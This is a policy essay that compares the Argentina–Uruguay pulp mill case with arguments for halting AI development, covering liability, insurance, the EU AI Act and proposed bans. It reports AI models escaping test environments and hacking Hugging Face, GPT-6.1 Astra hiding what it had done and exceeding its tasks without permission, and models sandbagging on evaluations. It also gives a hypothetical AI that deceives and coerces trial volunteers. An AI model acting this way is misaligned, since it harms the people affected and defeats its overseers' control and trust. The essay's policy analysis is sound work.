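Argentina had a treaty that entitled it to notice of the mills and a court whose jurisdiction both countries had accepted, but a country that fears an AI model trained abroad has neither. Linford (2026) reports in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that twenty countries and the European Union asked the United Nations in September 2026 for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance, but the United States and China did not join them. That same week, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, were asking for such rules, according to *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026).

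In 2010, the Court recognized a general duty to assess activities that risk significant harm across a border, and a government could still invoke it. But the Court was referring to industrial activity, and it could hear such a case only if the other government accepted its jurisdiction.

The parties also differ, since Uruguay answered to Argentina for a mill it had licensed, whereas AI companies mostly answer to individuals and regulators under national law. Stopping Orion would have stopped the only mill under construction, while stopping one AI company would leave its competitors working. That is a good argument against halting a single company, but not against halting all of them.

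### What a halt would cost

A halt delays benefits for everyone, including people whom the technology would never have harmed. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. It found that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, and that the technology has useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*, by Linford (2026), reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI.

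The best reply to Altman is that the people harmed by AI may not be the ones who benefit from access to it, and may never have agreed to the trade. Residents of Gualeguaychú made the same complaint about a mill whose jobs and taxes went to Uruguay. A delay also only postpones most benefits, though a patient who needed a treatment during the delay would lose more than a shareholder would.

Those who favor letting developers proceed can also point to false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because the company feared people would use it for disinformation and spam. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

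But GPT-2 could do little more than write passable paragraphs, so its record is a poor guide to systems that act on their own. Experts have also erred in the other direction. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The break-in was not a loss of control as the experts defined it, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. But it was more than most readers of their report would have expected within five months.

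### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The report gives a good example of governments acting too early. Some decided that models needed stricter risk management if training them took more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, so a model can now become more capable while staying below the training threshold.

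A problem with waiting is that tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. In a separate study of more than 300,000 real medical conversations, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

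Supporters of release can use these studies to argue that only real use produces good evidence. This is true of many harms, but relying on real use makes the first users part of the experiment. The argument also undermines the claim that developers will catch dangerous models in time, since they would have to catch them with tests done before release, which by this argument don't produce good evidence.

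The dilemma therefore does not settle whether developers should proceed, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy. But it favours measures that produce evidence and are easy to reverse, such as reporting accidents and letting outsiders test models. These would provide evidence about the effects of AI, as joint monitoring did for the Orion mill.

### Making the best-informed party pay

In the pulp mill case, Argentina had to find out what Botnia already knew. AI developers have a similar advantage because they know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how a model performed on internal tests, and keep much of this to themselves. If they must pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to act on what they know, even if nobody else knows it.

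Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has developed this argument furthest, though he bases it on American tort law rather than the Court's decisions. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he adds that liability works even when people disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to choose an acceptable level of risk in advance, while a court can wait for an actual injury. A developer who is sure that its model is safe can back that belief with its own money.

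Weil would first apply strict liability to training and releasing AI systems that are hard to predict or control, so that an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Under ordinary negligence law, that person must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and not building the system does not count as one. Weil compares this to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger of driving such a heavy car. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, and *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

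A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, Senate Bill 358, shows how this might work. Suppose a user tells an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and hides what it did. The original developer would have to pay the victims if they proved that the conduct would be unlawful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

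The bill partly addresses the worry of Bengio and colleagues that victims may struggle to trace a harm to one of the many companies involved. Geistfeld (2026), however, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate insurance coverage and could cost the people it protects more than the extra safety is worth. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would limit it to cases where the developer can reduce and insure the remaining risk. An AI financial adviser would fail that test, because nobody can insure every customer against a market crash. These are good reasons to keep strict liability out of some ordinary uses of AI, but they have little bearing on disasters.

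### Charging for near misses

Disasters are harder to cover through liability, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of disaster when a smaller accident shows that their system could easily have caused a catastrophe. A jury would do this by adding punitive damages, meaning money beyond compensation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a worked example. An AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

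0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each of the hundred would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This sum makes the developer bear the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach a court. If the chance of both is one in ten, a developer deciding whether to release the system expects to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the risk. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award must be, and at some point the developer cannot pay it either.

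Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such warnings are unlikely. He also worries that developers will learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he proposes to base punitive damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This is the right principle, but it gives juries another number to estimate.

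American courts would also have to change their rules. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the due process problem and questions whether such an unpredictable penalty would make developers more careful. Weil replies that a regulator must also estimate the chance of catastrophe, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study an actual failure. He is right about that, but one failure may still be a poor basis for deciding whether the chance was 0.2 per cent or 0.02 per cent, a difference that changes the award tenfold.

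### Insurance before release

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance for training and releasing advanced systems, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release its model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. This would restrain companies that underrate the danger or expect no near misses, and it would make developers pay for risk from the day of release, before any injury.

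Compulsory insurance shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to convince a sceptical outsider before it can proceed. In 2006, by contrast, Uruguay could build unless Argentina proved its case. Weil calls the result "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation in advance. The insurance requirement is the best part of his scheme because it does not rely on an accident to reveal the danger.

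Insurers may not want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites press reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Some insurers are launching policies specifically for AI, as *Acting with AI* (2026) notes. But if few will cover the most advanced models, compulsory insurance would in effect halt their development without anyone having voted to do so. Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that never has to pay damages has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause.

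*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes another model, taken from nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for certain critical accidents, without proof of fault, but only up to a fixed limit. It would have to carry insurance up to that limit, which makes the risk insurable. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would have the government insure the rest and charge each developer according to its risk.

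Weil rejects a limit on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI systems of any capability, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This would give developers the right incentives, but in practice the public would pay for most of a trillion-dollar disaster under either scheme, and a government premium would at least charge for that in advance.

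Liability is also weak across borders, which matters here because the pulp mill dispute concerned a river shared by two countries. Weil would like a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforce each other's judgments, but doubts it is feasible. Without one, someone in another country harmed by an American or Chinese model may win a case at home but collect no damages.

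### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, so the EU does not rely on victims to sue. Providers of the most advanced models must guard against cyberattacks, manipulation of users, violations of basic rights and people losing control of the AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

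The Commission can now demand documents and information from a provider (European Commission, *Article 91*). Its AI Office can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate models both before and after their release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

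In 2006, Argentina had no equivalent of the powers in Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act. Article 92 gives the Commission access to the developer's own information and to independent experts, whom Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the Court should have used. Article 93 lets the Commission demand precautions once an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is easier to show than irreparable damage. Oddly, the article does not apply that test to withdrawing a model, a more drastic step that need only be necessary and appropriate.

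The Act still lets developers proceed, because a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing the danger. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 reported that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The fines are also modest, since 3 per cent of turnover is about eleven days' sales. The power to remove a model from a market of some 450 million people is a greater threat than the fines.

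### Training a model and releasing it

The Court's distinction between building a mill and operating one roughly corresponds to that between training a model and releasing it. Like a half-built mill, a model that nobody outside the company can use should do outsiders little harm. The distinction suits AI better in one respect, because a company can test a finished model before the public uses it, whereas nobody could sample Orion's effluent before the mill ran. A government that stops training has to decide without those test results.

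OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a check at release can work. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but its own researchers raised concerns during testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did not follow instructions closely enough, tried to hide what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September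 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI thus held back a finished product it had already paid to develop. A pulp mill that never opens loses decades of income, but an AI company replaces its models so quickly that shelving one may cost it only a few weeks of sales. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A regulator's threat to block a release is therefore more believable than the Court's threat to dismantle a mill.

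Governments have also intervened at this stage. In the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so it could assess the model's capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The public got access on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities.

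However, OpenAI judged its own model by its own standards, and a company under more commercial pressure might have released it. One model's failure also does not show how many dangerous models would pass the same tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easy to catch because it was not good enough at deception.

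A more basic objection is that public release may be the wrong time for the check. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so the harm reached an outsider at a stage comparable to the mill's construction. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than any they sell. A model that writes software and runs experiments for its developer is already operating, even if no customer has seen it. One of the five conditions for leaving a builder to bear the risk was that harm begins only after a step that outsiders can see, but outsiders cannot see when internal use begins. For AI, the equivalent of the Orion mill's opening day is the day a company first lets a new model act on real computer systems. Insurers and regulators would need notice before that day, because a check at public release would come too late.

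## The case for halting AI development before danger is proved

Notice before a model's first use helps only if somebody can still prevent or repair the harm, as is possible with most software accidents. People who want to halt AI development usually worry about graver dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that permanently escapes human control. They can argue that the Court's 2006 approach is useless against these dangers, which may meet none of the five conditions for letting a builder proceed at its own risk.

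### The five conditions and the gravest dangers

Harm from AI can begin before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open investigations as early as December 2026 into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents left test environments and hacked other companies. Outsiders might never see the most dangerous step, because a company could use a model to design a better one, and use that one to design the next, without releasing any of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such a process might produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years.

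A company cannot reverse the publication of an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. While the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can change it or switch it off. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them and train the copy to ignore its safeguards. A regulator can order the company to take the weights down, but nobody can recall the copies. Theft of unpublished weights creates the same problem. Publishing the weights of a weak model does little harm and helps outside researchers. The danger is that somebody discovers a harmful ability after publication, when it is too late to withdraw the model.

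Money cannot make up for mass deaths, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim. Even when a court can put a price on the harm, the limit on what a company can pay weakens the deterrent. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm:

- The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.
- The most the company can expect to lose is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

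Liability therefore gives the company only a tenth of the deterrent it needs. If a precaution cost $20 billion and halved the chance of disaster, it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the company only $5 billion, so the company would lose money by taking it. This fraction stays the same whether the chance of disaster is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, because it depends only on the company's assets and the size of the harm. Higher damages would not help, since the company would already be bankrupt.

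Executives have another reason to be careful, since a global disaster would hurt them too. But a person who weighs only their own life against a large fortune may accept a risk that nobody should impose on billions of others. Compulsory insurance would raise the sum at stake, though private insurers could not cover $10 trillion either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says liability alone cannot ensure safety and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

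AI also has no joint monitor like CARU. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions two partial substitutes. The United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees. Both are useful, but a government can choose what to report on a hotline, and Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily.

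Finally, no one has the authority to order a worldwide stop. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to restrain only one government, while a halt to AI development might have to cover several companies in several countries. And if a system had already escaped its developer's control, the developer could not obey an order to stop it.

### Why proof might come too late

This argument concerns what would happen if the danger were real, and offers little evidence of how likely it is. In 2006 the Hatfield experts could judge the Orion mill by the record of similar mills. There is no such record for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, because nobody has built it yet.

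Advocates of a halt therefore rely heavily on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which a minority of respondents, 38 per cent, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are judgments, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

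There is also some direct evidence. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden answers, and that models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that developers do not fully control today's models, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, since people have survived these failures and developers can learn from them. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest problems may appear only when models are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

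Under the test the Court applied in 2006, a request based on this evidence would almost certainly fail. That test is reasonable when evidence of danger builds up before the worst damage occurs. With superintelligence, the first conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself, in which case a rule that requires conclusive evidence could not prevent it. But the same reasoning could justify halting any technology for which someone can imagine an irreversible disaster. Advocates of a halt need to show that the danger is plausible as well as irreversible, and they disagree about how to do so.

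### What advocates propose and what they must prove

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban would not require proof of danger, and developers would have to convince both scientists and the public before it was lifted.

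This puts the burden of proof on developers and sets a very high standard. People may refuse a technology that scientists consider safe, so the requirement of public support does not depend on evidence, but it is defensible because the public would bear the risk. The larger gap is practical, because the statement is only a few lines long and does not specify when ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence.

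In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

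Under the bill, the government would have to prove what a system can do, but not that it had harmed anyone. The ban covers any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. But any precaution restricts things for what they could do, including the permits that Uruguay required before Orion could open.

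Reason has a better objection. One of the six traits is the ability to automate AI research, and the sponsors say that today's models can do this. By their own account, the bill would make it a crime to possess leading models that people already use. A ban on the next dangerous step is much easier to justify than a ban on systems whose effects people can already observe. Unlike the Statement, the permanent ban also sets no conditions for lifting it, so Congress would have to repeal it even if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe.

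The bill had little chance of passing Congress in 2026, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

Under a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods and track AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

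The chip limit and the training limits fit together fairly well. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. But they could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so a small group could easily train a modest model without approval.

Inspectors would have to prove only that a training run was too large. That is much easier to check than danger, but size is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that better methods keep making models of a given size more capable, so they chose a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation the draft treaty would allow. The treaty would stop developers from training many models that are probably harmless, and it might still miss a dangerous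 one if somebody found a much more efficient method.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium in 2023, before the current alarm, and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

**Halts triggered by measured capabilities.** Under this approach, development continues until tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, then stops unless the developer's safeguards have improved to match. Amodei supports a version of this, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The approach requires more evidence than the other three proposals because someone must measure the ability before a halt.

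A conditional halt to AI development resembles the order that Judge ad hoc Vinuesa wanted in 2006, which would have suspended construction until Uruguay completed the treaty's consultation procedure. In both cases work stops for a specific reason and resumes when the builder has dealt with it. But Vinuesa's suspension would have been easier to run. Judges could have checked CARU's files to see whether Uruguay had informed it, whereas a test can miss what a model can do, especially if the model underperforms on purpose. The treaty's steps also had deadlines, while nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous model safe.

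Lawmakers could reduce the difference by listing the steps that end a halt, such as a security audit and a fixed set of independent tests. But a developer could complete every step and still have an unsafe model. In the pulp mill case, Vinuesa wanted to protect the right to consultation itself, so completing the procedure would have satisfied that right.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland expects officials to face disputes over which models are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still let the government block models. That is sensible if officials can act before a company starts using the model internally.

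### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

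Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that six weeks will make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland compared the six weeks with a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14.

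| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

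Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all the figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but the contrast between the first two rows is still informative. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold, so they can probably recover much of the lost time. A waiting period applies again with each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

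The estimate of two or three days does not measure everything the delay might achieve. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, it will have prevented irreversible harm. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Outsiders cannot easily check, which is a weakness of any voluntary halt.

### Rivals who keep working

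Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He has a commercial interest in continuing, but he is also asking for laws that would restrict his own company.

The concern about rivals is well founded. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

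Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company develops it and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If stopping only hands the lead to the rival, then by the company's own estimate, stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 60 per cent.

However, stopping might also help to bring about an international agreement. Suppose such an agreement would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent, and let *q* be the probability that stopping leads to one. Stopping is then the better choice when

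90*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80, which means *q* > 2/3.

Few companies could expect their own pause to have that much influence, so the argument against stopping alone is strong on these numbers. But it depends on the company being safer than its rivals, and several companies can believe this about themselves at once even though they cannot all be right.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan gives up some of the American lead for a chance of agreement. It suits a government better than a company, because a government can negotiate and stop all its companies together.

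### Precaution against a halt

A halt could also do irreversible harm by delaying treatments for people who will die without them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian power and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Amodei adds that good AI systems may be among the best defences against dangerous ones. Someone who wants to avoid serious and irreversible harm can therefore cite precaution for or against a halt.

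A rough comparison shows how much depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, a ten-year halt would cost about 30 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a halt would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

30 million / 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points.

Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and that ten years of safety research could halve it, should strongly favour the halt, while someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 per cent should oppose it. The calculation leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and the lesser harms that could come from either halting or continuing.

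The halt also has to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. If researchers learn nothing useful in those ten years, developers will face the same risk afterwards. A ban on training advanced models might even slow safety research, because researchers would have fewer of them to study. The case for a halt is much stronger if the halt comes with a plan for using the time.

### Which dangers justify a halt

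Many harms from AI are reversible, or at least small enough for somebody to pay for. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive most of the large dangers they list, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and wars. But a war or pandemic that humanity survives can still kill millions of people, whom no court can compensate. The five conditions are therefore a more useful way to separate the dangers than whether humanity would survive them.

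| Danger | Can someone repair or pay for it? | Can someone stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice from a chatbot | Usually, unless someone dies | Usually, because the company can change or withdraw the model |
| Fraud and ordinary hacking | Mostly, if victims can trace the source | Often, if the company runs the model itself |
| Misuse of published weights | Depends on what the model can do | No, once copies have spread |
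| An engineered pandemic | No | Probably only before the attacker gets help from the model |
| Permanent loss of control | No | Only before it happens |

Letting developers proceed at their own risk is reasonable for the first two dangers in the table. Early victims provide evidence, companies can usually compensate them, and a regulator can act before the damage becomes very large. A general halt would deprive millions of people of a useful technology to prevent harms that less drastic measures can limit.

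The approach fails for engineered pandemics and permanent loss of control, because a later judgment cannot repair the harm and a stop order may come too late. Publishing a model's weights raises the same problem only if the model could help cause such a disaster. For these dangers, it makes sense to require evidence of safety before the irreversible step, even without proof that the step would be disastrous.

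But one model can present several of these dangers at once. The same system might answer customers' questions, help a criminal design a virus and do research on its successor. Regulators could attach the requirement to particular uses. A company could sell access to a model at its own risk, but would need approval before publishing the weights or letting the model conduct AI research. This would be less disruptive than halting all development, but someone would have to inspect what companies do internally, and a model that could escape during testing would need a check before its training was complete.
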